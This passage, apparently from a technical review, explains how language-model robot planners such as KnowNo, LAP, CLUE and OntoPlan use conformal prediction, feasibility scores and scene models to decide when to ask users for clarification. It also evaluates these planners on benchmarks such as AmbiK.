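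With a target of 85%, the set contains both bowls, so the robot asks which one the user means. At 95% it also contains an action that hardly fits the command. At 75% the set is empty, and the robot still asks for help, because KnowNo does so whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one option. A target of 99% would require a 20th score, but there are only 19, so the robot would have to keep every option. The engineer would need at least 99 examples before the robot could rule any out.

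The guarantee comes from counting ranks. Suppose the new command comes from the same source as the 19 examples. Its score is 1 minus the confidence in its right answer, though nobody knows the right answer yet. This score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. For 17 of the 20 ranks, it is no higher than the 17th calibration score, 0.66, so the right answer has a confidence of at least 0.34 and is in the set. The coverage is therefore 17/20, or 85%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the general proof that coverage is at least 1 − ε and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1).

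That figure is an average over all the calibration samples the engineer might have drawn. An unlucky sample produces a cut-off with lower coverage, and the robot uses that cut-off for every later command. With 19 examples and a target of 85%, the true coverage varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 examples and a stricter guarantee, under which the target holds for 99% of possible samples. Meeting this guarantee for a target of 85% requires calibrating for about 89%. Labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

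### The price of poor confidence scores

The ranking argument holds even if the confidences are inaccurate. If a model always gives each of the five letters a probability of 0.2, every calibration score is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.2, and every set contains all five options. Coverage is then perfect, but the robot asks about every command. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point about scores that are pure noise. The sets are then random selections of answers, which are large enough to contain the right one at the guaranteed rate but are useless.

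Ren and colleagues saw a milder case when they replaced their usual model, Google's PaLM-2L, with text-davinci-003, which gave CLARA its best results. It favoured the letters D and E over A and B, whatever the options were. KnowNo still met its target of 85% but asked for help in 86% of the kitchen trials, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports a more extreme case, in which Gemma3-1B, a very small language model, steered an agent through a grid of coloured objects with six possible actions. The model was often very confident in a wrong action. At a coverage target of 95%, every prediction set contained all six actions, and the agent asked for help at every step. Fine-tuning the model with an objective that penalises sets with more than one action reduced the average set size to 1.109 and the help rate to 9.7%, with coverage of 98.7%. Ordinary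 fine-tuning on the same missions reduced the help rate to 12.7%, so most of the gain came from making the model better at the task.

If the confidences equal the true probabilities, KnowNo's sets have the smallest average size possible for their coverage. This doesn't necessarily minimise the number of questions, because a set of two options and a set of four each lead to one question. Ren and colleagues leave minimising the number of questions directly to future work.

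### Plans with several steps

Applying the same cut-off separately to each step isn't enough for a longer task. If each set contains the right action 85% of the time and the misses are independent, all three sets in a three-step plan do so only 61% of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibrating each step gives limited information about whether the whole sequence will succeed.

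KnowNo treats the entire sequence as one example and scores it by its least confident step:

s = 1 − min over steps t of (the confidence in the right action at step t)

If the confidences in the right actions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the score is 0.4. The engineer computes q̂ from these scores as before. During a task the robot sees only one step at a time, but it can use the same cut-off at each. The lowest confidence in a sequence is above the cut-off exactly when every confidence in it is, so the right plan is in the sequence-level set exactly when each right action is in the set for its step. The target therefore applies to the whole plan. But the cut-off is lower than for single steps, so the individual sets tend to be larger.

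Some steps have several right answers, such as when a user would accept either Coke or Pepsi. Calibration then uses the acceptable action with the highest confidence, and the guarantee covers that action. If the robot asks the user, it lists the options in order of confidence, and the user should choose the first acceptable one.

### Results in simulation and on real robots

The simulation had a robot arm, three blocks and three bowls. Ren and colleagues introduced three kinds of difficulty: unusual descriptions (a bowl becomes a "receptacle"), vague numbers ("a few blocks") and vague positions ("next to the green bowl", when the user prefers one particular side). Many of the commands with unusual descriptions are still clear under the definitions used here, since "receptacle" can only mean a bowl. KnowNo asked for help with 18% of the commands with unusual descriptions, 79% of those with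 vague numbers and 69% of those with vague positions.

KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 0.85, in 200 trials per setting. The main baseline, Simple Set, uses the model's probabilities without adjusting them and adds options in order of confidence until their total probability exceeds the target. At some success rates, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set. A method that had the model list possible answers itself succeeded 35% of the time on vague positions.

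Ren and colleagues also tried an ensemble that resembles CLARA's context sampling. They ran the model 20 times with different example prompts and used the share of runs that chose each option as that option's confidence. The ensemble did well at moderate success rates but took 20 times as long. In some scenes none of the 20 runs picked the right option, so that option's confidence was zero, and beyond a certain point asking more questions brought no improvement.

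For the physical tests, the researchers adjusted Simple Set's target so that they could compare KnowNo and Simple Set at equal plan success. A plan succeeds if the robot chooses the right action, even if it fails to carry it out.

| Test and method | Plan success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 0.87 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 0.87 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
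| Kitchen, no help | 0.62 | – | 0 |
| Sorting, KnowNo | 0.76 | 1.72 | 0.58 of steps, 0.92 of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 0.76 | 2.04 | 0.72 of steps, all trials |
| Sorting, no help | 0.41 | – | 0 |

In the kitchen, a mobile robot fetched items, put them in drawers or threw them away. In the sorting task, an arm placed three toy foods on one of two plates according to a person's tastes, but the prompt included only some of those tastes. The target for sorting was 75%, and the robot still had to ask at least once in 92% of trials. Many of those questions were unavoidable, because nothing in the scene shows whether someone likes peanut butter.

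The 67% help rate in the kitchen trials is harder to excuse. Ren and colleagues drew the commands evenly from seven types, four of which are clear under the definitions used here. These include "Bring me a Coke" and "Bring me a cola" when either brand will do. If the trials matched the stated mix, the other three types made up only 43% of them. Even if the robot asked for help with all of those, it must also have asked about at least two in five of the clear commands. The paper doesn't break down the help rate by type of command, so the robot may have asked needless questions more often than that.

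Ren and colleagues also tested KnowNo with a two-armed robot, using only instructions they considered ambiguous, mostly because the instructions didn't specify which arm to use. KnowNo asked for help with 92% of these and had a plan success rate of 84%. In ten trials on the real robot, it succeeded nine times and asked for help nine times.

### Similar cases, truthful people and working grippers

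The guarantee holds only if new commands resemble the calibration examples. A robot calibrated in one office kitchen may meet different objects and habits in a family home. The model can change too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the questions and the trained models fixed and changed only how the models ran, by varying the numerical precision of the weights and the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less extreme. It used the same score as KnowNo, 1 minus the confidence in the right answer.

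On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, eight small models averaged 0.902 coverage when they were calibrated and used under the same settings, close to the target of 0.90. When they were calibrated under different settings and then used at low precision and low temperature, coverage fell to 0.639 on average and 0.508 in the worst case. A low temperature shifts probability to the model's most probable answer, so a right answer in second place easily drops below a cut-off calibrated at a higher temperature. The effect varied widely between models and datasets, and in some cases coverage rose. One remedy is to calibrate under every likely setting and keep the lowest cut-off, which makes the sets larger.

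The guarantee can still hold in new surroundings. Wang and colleagues calibrated their agent in one grid world and tested it in another with a different layout and different objects. Coverage over 80 missions was 98.1%, above the 95% target.

KnowNo also assumes that the user answers every question correctly, which evidence from a related task suggests is optimistic. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) had a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, write questions about scenes with several similar objects. Crowdworkers answered the questions, and the VLM then identified the right object from the answer in 79.4% of cases. Some of the failures may be the model's rather than the person's, but both kinds of error would make a robot less reliable.

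The third assumption is that the robot perceives the scene correctly and can carry out the action it chooses. In the kitchen, individual actions succeeded about 86% of the time, which explains why a plan success rate of 0.87 became a task success rate of 0.76. In the sorting task, the object detector often confused items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues kept such items out of the same scene. If the planner's text lists the wrong objects, conformal prediction cannot correct the error.

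Even when all three assumptions hold, the 85% is an average over all commands. KnowNo could still meet its target while covering nearly every clear command and far fewer of the ambiguous ones, so guaranteeing coverage within each category requires calibrating each category separately.

### One action, several actions and none

The size of the set indicates whether the model rates one action or several as plausible. It often matches whether the command is clear or ambiguous, but Ren and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. With a Sprite, a Coke and some crisps on the counter, the user says "Put the soda in the drawer." There are two drawers, so both the soda and the drawer are unspecified. KnowNo's set contained only one action, putting the Coke in the top drawer. The user happened to mean the top drawer, so the trial counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the result to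 the model's bias towards top drawers.

The statistical guarantee permits this kind of guess. If nine out of ten users mean the top drawer, a robot that always chooses it and never asks is right 90% of the time, above a target of 85%. KnowNo controls the success rate and recognises ambiguity only as far as it must to reach that rate. Testing whether it notices ambiguity at all requires pairs of commands that differ only in whether they are ambiguous. Ivanova and colleagues built AmbiK to provide such pairs.

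Infeasible commands have no output of their own. Take "bring the mug" in a kitchen without one. There are four possible outcomes:

- The set contains only "fetch the glass". The robot brings the glass.
- It contains "fetch the glass" and "fetch the bowl". The robot asks which of the two the user wants, and the user has to stop it.
- It contains only "an option not listed here". This is the closest KnowNo comes to a refusal, but the intended response is for the user to supply the missing action, and there isn't one.
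- It is empty. The robot asks for help without having anything to suggest.

Under KnowNo's rules, the user halts the robot when the right action isn't among the options. This prevents some mistakes, but the user still has to discover that the command is impossible, and the rule doesn't help in the first case, where the robot never asks. An empty set doesn't mean the command is infeasible either. In the microwave example, with a target of 75%, the set was empty because two feasible actions had split the probability.

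Refusal isn't the right answer in any of the scenario types that Ren and colleagues describe, so the experiments provide no evidence about infeasible commands. An engineer could add such commands to the calibration examples and label "an option not listed here" as correct. The guarantee would then cover them, but the same label would also apply when the planner had failed to propose a feasible action. If the set contained only this option, the robot would have no basis for choosing between declining and asking what else it could do. Later work on policy steering calibrates "none of the above" as an outcome and gives it its own response.

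### Turning the set into a question

The simplest way for KnowNo to ask for help is to read out the options, but it can also turn them into a more natural question. For example, if the set contains "put peanut butter in blue plate" and "put peanut butter in green plate", a simple rule produces "Do you like peanut butter or not?" For the kitchen and two-armed robots, a language model writes the question from the set.

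The robot's question can offer only the options in the set. When several options would suit the command, KnowNo's calibration ensures only that the set includes the suitable option in which the model has the most confidence. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses the same quantile step but a stricter score, which penalises leaving out any suitable option. The robot can then ask about all the suitable options instead of guessing a preference the user hasn't stated.

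*Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) also lets the robot take another camera view, which is sometimes better than asking the user. A new view can reveal a hidden object, but not what the user prefers.

When a set is large, the robot has to decide what to ask about. A natural measure of a question's value is its information gain, which is I(Y; C | x) from above with the answer to that question as the clarification C. Estimating it directly requires trustworthy probabilities. Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, avoid this requirement by choosing the question expected to leave the smallest prediction set. They justify this with a bound showing that, at a given coverage, a small average set size limits the entropy. In games of 20 Questions, their method identified the object more reliably and with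 fewer questions than earlier methods.

Terashima and colleagues avoid the model's probabilities in a different way. Their robot treats all candidate objects as equally likely and has a VLM list six attributes of each: colour, size, shape, text, material and illustration. If T is the object the user wants and v runs over the values of attribute a, the information gain is:

IG(a) = H(T) − Σᵥ p(v) H(T | a = v)

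With four drinks on a table, H(T) is 2 bits. Suppose two are red, one is blue and one is green. Asking about colour identifies the drink if the answer is "blue" or "green" and leaves 1 bit if the answer is "red", which happens half the time. The expected remaining entropy is 0.5 bits, so the gain is 1.5 bits. If two of the drinks are large and two are small, asking about size gains 1 bit. If all four have different names on their labels, asking about the text gains the full 2 bits, so the robot chooses that question.

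When attributes tie, the robot prefers the one that people remember best. Terashima and colleagues based the order on a survey of 1,200 people, who looked at a picture of an object, closed it and ranked the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text ranked first for books, drinks and treats, colour for cups and bins, and shape for stuffed toys. Size ranked last in every category.

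On 120 scenes from a university campus, the method led to the right object in 88.5% of cases after one question. A VLM that wrote its questions freely reached the 79.4% mentioned above, and one that had to choose a single attribute itself reached 73.7%. Participants also ranked the new method's questions as the easiest to answer. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to information gain. For one set of books, both the 73.7% method and the new one asked about colour, but only the new one listed the choices ("the red, orange or white one"). Naming the options may account for part of the improvement. The comparison also didn't include a version without the survey ranking, so the ranking's contribution is unknown.

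The experiment used only scenes in which one well-chosen question was enough, assumed perfect object detection and involved no real robot. Terashima and colleagues propose using KnowNo to decide when to ask and their own method to decide what to ask. But treating every object in KnowNo's set as equally likely would discard the confidences that produced the set. The formula also assumes that the user's answer matches at least one candidate, so it doesn't cover a user who wants a green book when the robot can see only a red, an orange and a white one.

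## Other signals: reasoning before scoring, feasibility scores, attention and scene checks

The spread that CLARA and KnowNo rely on can show that several actions compete, but not that all of them are impossible. Later systems add other information: reasoning that the model writes before scoring its options, a feasibility score for each option, the model's internal attention to the image, or an explicit description of the scene.

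### Introspective planning: reasoning before scoring

KnowNo's planner goes straight from a list of options to a letter. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) has the planner reason about the options first, guided by explanations of similar cases.

The system uses a store of explanations built from 400 commands, each with a scene. For every command, a language model proposed several actions, people supplied the valid ones, and the model explained why those were valid. Having the right answers in the prompt makes the model less likely to produce a plausible defence of a wrong one. When a new command arrives, the system finds the three stored commands closest in meaning and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then proposes actions and reasons about which are suitable and safe.

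Suppose the command is "place the tray in the oven", and there is a metal tray and a plastic one. Both fit the command, but a stored explanation about a plastic bowl on a hot stove could lead the model to rule out the plastic tray before it scores anything.

The method has two versions. In the direct version, the model lists the valid options. In the conformal version, the system applies a calibrated cut-off as KnowNo does, but with the reasoning already in the prompt. Either way, if several options remain, the robot asks for clarification.

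A help rate of 60% doesn't reveal whether the robot asked about the right 60% of commands, so Liang and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately:

overask rate = clear commands that lead to a question / all clear commands

overstep rate = wrong actions taken without asking / all actions taken without asking

They also report how often the set contains exactly the valid options. The main test had 200 kitchen and household commands, many involving hazards, and used GPT-4 Turbo. The two conformal methods had a target success rate of 85%. All figures are percentages:

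| Method | Success | Help rate | Overask | Overstep | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| Model lists valid options, no stored explanations | 82.5 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 36.2 | 73.5 |
| Stored explanations written without the right answers | 88.0 | 65.0 | 2.6 | 26.1 | 81.5 |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 58.0 |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 93.0 |

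The overask rates are consistent with a test containing 78 clear commands. KnowNo asked about 40 of them, and the conformal version of introspective planning asked about 5. Some of KnowNo's questions were arguably sensible. Liang and colleagues label a command clear if only one reading is safe, so they count it as needless to ask which bowl to microwave when one is plastic and the other metal.

The overstep rate fell because the reasoning let the robot act on far more commands without asking, while the number of wrong actions stayed about the same. The help rates imply that KnowNo acted without asking on about 45 commands, and 35.3% of 45 is roughly 16 wrong actions. The conformal version acted without asking on about 74, and 21.6% of 74 is also roughly 16. Similar counts are expected, since the engineers calibrated both methods for the same success rate.

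Having the model list the valid options removed most of the needless questions, even without stored explanations. The explanations mainly reduced overstepping, and they helped much more when the model had the right answers while writing them.

The direct version did best on every measure in the table but has no statistical guarantee. The conformal version assumes that exactly one option is right, which doesn't suit a command with several valid readings. Liang and colleagues also tried calibrating over whole combinations of options, but the resulting sets were too large to be useful.

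Two further tests, each with 200 commands of the kind used for KnowNo, measured performance on clear and ambiguous commands separately. The direct version asked for clarification on 1.0% of the clear commands and 90.5% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 36.5% and 85.5% for KnowNo. With unfamiliar objects and instructions, it found the exact set in 84 of 100 new cases. Its model calls cost about twice as much as KnowNo's, and someone has to supply the right answers for the stored cases, though 100 to 200 cases gave most of the benefit.

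There is much less evidence on infeasible commands. The nearest cases are requests that are dangerous in themselves, such as "put the metal bowl in the microwave". In a test of only safety-critical commands, the direct version's sets included an unsafe option 6% of the time, compared with 64% for KnowNo. But none of the measures covers whether the robot declined. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell types of uncertainty apart, which they consider a concern for safety-critical uses.

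### LAP: multiplying confidence by feasibility

Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners*, keep KnowNo's multiple-choice format and adjust the confidence in each option:

adjusted score = confidence × feasibility score

The idea comes from SayCan, which had to train its feasibility score. Training one for every possible household action would take a lot of data, so LAP uses two substitutes that need no training. The first is 1 if every object named in the option is on the robot's list of detected objects, and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability that the language model answers "True" when shown the scene and the proposed action and asked whether the action is "possible and safe". The best version in the kitchen tests multiplied the two scores.

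Suppose a counter holds a white mug, a glass and a sponge, and the user says "bring me my coffee cup". The planner may propose fetching a "coffee cup" just because the user mentioned one. With invented numbers:

| Option | Confidence | Objects present | Possible and safe | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee cup | 0.48 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Fetch the white mug | 0.38 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
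| Fetch the glass | 0.10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Fetch the sponge | 0.04 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

With a cut-off of 0.2, the unadjusted confidences leave two options, so the robot asks about a cup that isn't there. The adjusted scores leave only the white mug, which is probably what the user meant. The second score covers cases that an object list can't, such as the metal bowl and the microwave, where both objects are present but the action is unsafe.

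The same arithmetic can also hide a false premise. Suppose there is no mug, and the planner gives 0.6 to fetching the missing coffee cup and 0.3 to fetching the glass. LAP removes the cup, which leaves the glass as the only option above the cut-off. The robot would have asked before the adjustment, but now it brings the glass, because LAP checks whether each action is feasible, not whether it fulfils the command.

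#### When every option is impossible

Suppose a user asks the robot to put a large kettle in a drawer, and both drawers are too shallow. The planner gives the top drawer 0.6 and the bottom drawer 0.4, and their feasibility scores are 0.04 and 0.01. The adjusted scores are 0.024 and 0.004. LAP compares these scores directly with its cut-off, so it would normally drop both options and ask for help.

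A developer might instead rescale the scores so that they add up to 1 again, for example to compute an entropy. Dividing by their sum, 0.028, gives 0.86 for the top drawer and 0.14 for the bottom one. The entropy falls from 0.97 bits before the adjustment to 0.59 bits, so the robot looks more certain about an impossible command than it did before checking feasibility. The low sum was the evidence that nothing would work, and dividing by it destroys that evidence. (If every score is exactly 0, the division is undefined.)

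A simple remedy is to test the highest feasibility score separately and consider declining when it is very low. This still depends on the planner's suggestions, so if the planner overlooked a cupboard that would hold the kettle, the robot would refuse a feasible request. LAP without rescaling avoids the false certainty but, like KnowNo, responds to an empty set the same way it responds to two good options.

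#### Results

Mullen and Manocha compared LAP with KnowNo on KnowNo's own tasks, using GPT-4 for both. They varied the cut-off to compare how often each method needed help at the same success rate. In the tabletop simulation, at 60% success, the version of LAP that uses only the object check needed help on 8.9% of tasks and KnowNo on 30.1%. In the kitchen tasks, at 70% success, the combined version needed help on 42% and KnowNo on 63%. Both success rates are well below the 85% that Ren and colleagues aimed for. The kitchen robot had no arm, so it drove to the chosen object and a person picked it up. In the simulation, a prompt that asked GPT-4 to state whether it was certain or uncertain came close to LAP, with 77% success.

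Mullen and Manocha's help rate counts only the cases where more than one option remains. It leaves out those where no option remains, even though LAP's robot is supposed to ask for help then too. Multiplying by a feasibility score can only lower an option's score, so LAP may end up with no options more often, and some of the reported reduction in help requests could come from not counting those cases.

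KnowNo's developers explained in correspondence that their simulation used different prompt examples for each kind of ambiguity, which gave the model a hint about what to expect. Mullen and Manocha used the same examples throughout.

LAP helps with ambiguity by removing impossible or unsafe readings, so fewer commands look ambiguous. It has a partial test for infeasibility but no response for infeasible commands, and KnowNo's tasks don't include commands that the robot should decline. Even the benefit for ambiguity may not generalize well, since Ivanova and colleagues found AmbiK difficult for every method they tested, including LAP. In 2025 Mullen and Manocha revised the system and renamed it *LBAP*, describing the combination of scene information and world knowledge as Bayesian inference. They report the same reduction in the help rate, about a third at 70% success.

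### CLUE: reading ambiguity from attention

The planners above mostly work from a text list of objects. In *CLUE*, Abrini and Chetouani (2026) look for ambiguity in how a VLM processes the image. The model divides the image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches. When it processes a command, it gives each patch an attention weight, which controls how much that patch influences the model's representation of the words. With two apples on a table, the weights for "detect the apple" peak on both apples, while those for "detect the red apple" concentrate on one.

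CLUE takes these weights from layer 14 of PaliGemma 2, a VLM with 3 billion parameters. Each attention head in the layer computes its own weights. The system rescales each head's weights to sum to 1 over the image, then averages over heads and words to get a single map. A small image-processing network turns the map into a probability that the command is ambiguous. If the command seems ambiguous, a second fine-tuned version of the VLM generates a question.

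The separate detector is necessary because every dialogue used to train the second version contains at least one question. A model trained on these dialogues learns to ask even when the first command was clear.

The detector's training data came from about 4,000 pairs of images and commands. About half showed simulated tabletops, and the rest came from an older dataset. Every simulated scene contained at least two similar objects. A request for one of the duplicates was ambiguous, while a request for an object that appeared only once was clear. The detector therefore had to connect the duplicates to the command, not just notice them. For a harder test, Abrini and Chetouani labelled 100 real photographs, each with one clear and one ambiguous command.

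The reported metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged commands that are ambiguous) with recall (the share of ambiguous commands that the detector flags). On a balanced test, a detector that flags every command as ambiguous already gets an F1 of 0.667.

| Detector | F1, images like the training data | F1, real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map, last of the layers used fine-tuned | 0.846 | 0.765 |
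| Yes/no answer, same layer and instruction word | 0.683 | 0.713 |
| Yes/no answer, same layer, new instruction word | 0.876 | 0.798 |
| Yes/no answer, all layers up to 14, new instruction word | 0.907 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 3 27B, not fine-tuned | 0.699 | 0.589 |

The attention map outperforms the yes/no answer when both use the word "detect", which PaliGemma 2 had already learned to associate with finding objects. The yes/no answer does better when "detect" is replaced with "disambiguate", which has no such association. The experiment therefore doesn't show that attention is a better signal than the output. CLUE also outperforms an earlier detector, AmbResVLM, but that comparison uses CLUE's yes/no version, so it doesn't show this either.

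The attention map's advantage is that people can inspect it to see which objects compete, which could help the robot ask a better question. But with "disambiguate", the maps became too noisy to interpret. Attention also needed training to become useful. When Abrini and Chetouani froze the VLM and trained only the small network, F1 reached 0.726 at layer 14 and fell to 0.596 at layer 25.

On the real photographs, the attention detector flagged 87% of the ambiguous commands. Its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 41% of the clear ones, so a robot using it would ask many unnecessary questions.

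CLUE addresses only ambiguity about which object the user means and has no label for infeasible commands. If someone asks for an apple and there isn't one, the detector still has to choose between clear and ambiguous. Rescaling may make this worse, for much the same reason as in the kettle example. Each head's weights sum to 1 over the image however little attention the image received, and a later step rescales the map so its highest value is always 1. A weak match to a tomato could then look like a confident match to an apple. Abrini and Chetouani didn't test such commands, so this is a prediction based on the method.

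### OntoPlan: checking the command against a scene model

*ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the scene as explicit facts. Its model of a building records the rooms, how they connect, and the location and state of every object. The model also contains rules for deriving further facts. For example, if the robot enters a room carrying a toothbrush, the toothbrush is in that room too.

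GPT-4o interprets the command and searches this model for the relevant objects and places. It then asks the user, searches further or writes a formal goal. A conventional planning program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, checking that each action is possible at that point. If the planner fails, it returns a diagnosis that GPT-4o can use to revise the plan. The system computes no uncertainty score. It asks the user when GPT-4o decides from the search results that something is missing or unclear.

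On 10 ambiguous commands, OntoPlan reached the goal 8 times when a human user answered its questions, and once when every question got an automatic reply telling it to make reasonable assumptions. The user's answers were unusually helpful, though, and sometimes included an object's internal ID. OntoPlan's questions were often specific, such as listing three books and four possible bedrooms for "Bring the book I was reading yesterday". In one failure, it took "John's room" to be the playroom and didn't recover after the user corrected it.

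On 10 infeasible commands, OntoPlan responded to 9 with what Nam and colleagues call a clarification request. These responses vary in quality:

- Asked for five books, it reported finding only three and offered to continue with those.
- Asked to put the refrigerator in the microwave, it pointed out the difference in size and asked what the user was trying to achieve.
- Asked for a laptop on the fourth floor, it reported finding no laptop there, but not that the building has no fourth floor.
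- Asked for a briefcase that didn't exist, it wanted to know the colour and size.

The first two responses explain the problem to the user, which is most of what a good refusal should do. The briefcase question treats an infeasible command as ambiguous, so no answer could help. For the tenth command, "turn on the book", OntoPlan planned to turn on a lamp instead. Turning on a lamp is feasible, so the planning program did not reject the plan. LAP has the same weakness, since a feasible substitute can pass its check.

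Ten commands are too few to estimate a rate. Even in a random sample, 9 out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to almost 100%, and 8 out of 10 with one from about 44% to 97%. These commands weren't randomly sampled. The researchers wrote them by hand, and all the infeasible ones concern a single building. Nam and colleagues present the two sets as a way to examine behaviour, not to support statistical claims. The two comparison systems couldn't ask questions, so their poor results don't show how another system that can ask would perform.

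In a larger test of 150 ordinary commands in five buildings, OntoPlan succeeded on 89%, compared with 27% for the better of the two earlier planners. Success fell to 31% when GPT-4o wrote the action sequences directly, replacing the planning program. All 149 plans that OntoPlan returned were executable, but 16 failed to do what the user wanted, mostly because the system had chosen the wrong object or place, such as a bedroom for "the study". The automatic reply was on throughout, and none of the measures counted questions, so the test doesn't show how often OntoPlan would ask about clear commands.

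### What an explicit check gains and loses

There is some evidence that OntoPlan helps with both ambiguity and infeasibility, plausibly because it uses an explicit scene model. A lookup doesn't depend on disagreement between answers, so a search for a missing mug finds nothing even if the planner always substitutes a glass. The search also gives the robot a reason it can tell the user. The retest of CLARA, which had many more trials, also suggests that scene models help. In that retest, SG-CoT, which consults a structured scene description, did far better than CLARA on missing objects.

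A lookup is reliable only if the description is complete and correct. Nam and colleagues took theirs from a benchmark's annotations and assumed that the robot knew about every object. A real robot has to build the description from its sensors, so if a search for a mug finds nothing, there may be no mug or the detector may have missed it. The lookup gives the same answer in both cases, with no indication of doubt.

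Mullen and Manocha saw the opposite error when they had a VLM describe 20 scenes instead of giving LAP a perfect object list. In four scenes, the VLM reported objects that weren't there. A check against the VLM's list would have approved actions involving those objects. LAP's third feasibility score, which is a separate object detector's average confidence in the objects an option names, helped screen them out. In the simulation, where the object list was perfect, this graded score did worse than the yes/no check. A learned signal is therefore most useful where perception is unreliable.

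An explicit model also covers only what its designers put into it. One ambiguous command was to bring "the thing that broke while cooking yesterday" to the lobby. The user explained that this was the oven, and OntoPlan's plan to carry it there counted as a success, apparently because nothing in the model limits what the robot can lift. Adding new kinds of facts or abilities requires extending both the scene model and the planner's rules. A model of the building also cannot record which book someone had in mind, so the robot still needs a way to recognise when several feasible actions are plausible.

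Using both kinds of information makes sense if the system keeps the results separate. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) does part of this by estimating task clarity and task familiarity separately. But a familiar task can still be infeasible, as when a robot knows exactly how to fetch a mug but the kitchen has none. A scene check could catch that case, but it should run on the user's original request, before the planner can replace the mug with a glass. It would also have to recognize different names for the same object, or a robot whose object list contains a "mug" would refuse to bring a "coffee cup".

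## AmbiK: testing whether uncertainty rises when a clear command is made ambiguous

A model may be more uncertain about "he looks tired, can you help him?" than about "put the Coke in the top drawer" because the first command is ambiguous, or because the two differ in length, vocabulary or subject. Ivanova and colleagues built AmbiK to remove most differences other than ambiguity. It contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen commands, each with a clear and an ambiguous version that share a scene and most of their wording. In one pair, the scene has a ceramic mug and a glass one, and the user asks the robot to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug". If a model's uncertainty reflects ambiguity, it should be higher for "a mug".

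The two commands in a pair differ in more than ambiguity. The clear commands average 26 words and the ambiguous ones 21, so many pairs differ by more than an adjective. AmbiK also includes a second wording of each clear command with the same meaning, which could serve as a control. Comparing a model's uncertainty on the two wordings would show how much rewording alone changes it, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

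To build the scenes, Ivanova and colleagues sorted more than 750 foods and utensils into groups of similar items, such as types of yoghurt, and drew several items from each of a few randomly chosen groups. Language models wrote the commands, and three people on the team reviewed them. The reviewers also added any object in a clear command that was missing from the scene, so AmbiK tests whether a method can tell clear commands from ambiguous ones, but not whether it can recognise infeasible ones.

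### When the robot should ask

For Ivanova and colleagues, a command is ambiguous if at least one step of the plan leaves several choices open and a wrong choice could have undesirable consequences. They ignore earlier conversation, so "put the cup on the kitchen table" is ambiguous in a scene with several cups even if the user has just asked for the ceramic one. They divide ambiguous commands by the knowledge needed to resolve them:

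| Type | Share of pairs | Example | Should the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 42% | Put chopped vegetables in "a mixing bowl", with a large and a small bowl in the scene | Always |
| Common sense | 42.5% | Crack "two eggs" into the blender, with chicken and goose eggs in the scene | Usually not |
| Safety | 15.5% | "Heat up some water" for tea, with a kettle and a microwave in the scene | Usually not, though an obvious question is more acceptable |

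The shares don't show how often people give each kind of command. Safety examples were hard to collect, so the reviewers chose a safety example whenever it sounded adequate.

Under the definitions used here, most of the common-sense and safety commands are clear, because a sensible listener can identify the intended action. This weakens the researchers' objection to SaGC, the dataset behind CLARA, that its "ambiguous" commands are only underspecified and often don't require the robot to ask a question. The same objection applies to 58% of AmbiK's own ambiguous commands, although AmbiK labels them so that researchers can score them separately. Within SaGC, the objection is fair for "cook something delicious for me" if the user will be happy with anything, but not for "give a massage in the kitchen", where the robot has to find out who wants one.

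Some of the preference commands are debatable too. Derner screened all 420 preference pairs for a later test and kept only 171. The excluded pairs included 55 in which the choice was between interchangeable items, such as containers that differed only in material or size. Derner read the ambiguous commands from these 55 pairs without seeing their labels and would have carried out 45, asked about 9 and declined 1.

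### Methods and models

Ivanova and colleagues compared three methods that use conformal prediction. KnowNo keeps the options whose probability exceeds a calibrated cut-off, and LAP also factors in each option's feasibility. The third method, LofreeCP, was developed for question answering by Su and colleagues in 2024. It doesn't need token probabilities because it samples many answers and scores each mainly by how often it occurs. Frequencies are coarse, so it adjusts them using the entropy of the samples and the similarity in meaning between answers. It then calibrates a cut-off on the combined score, which is similar to applying KnowNo's calibration after CLARA's repeated sampling.

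There were also two baselines. In Binary, the model proposes one action and labels it "certain" or "uncertain". In No Help, it proposes one action and never asks for help.

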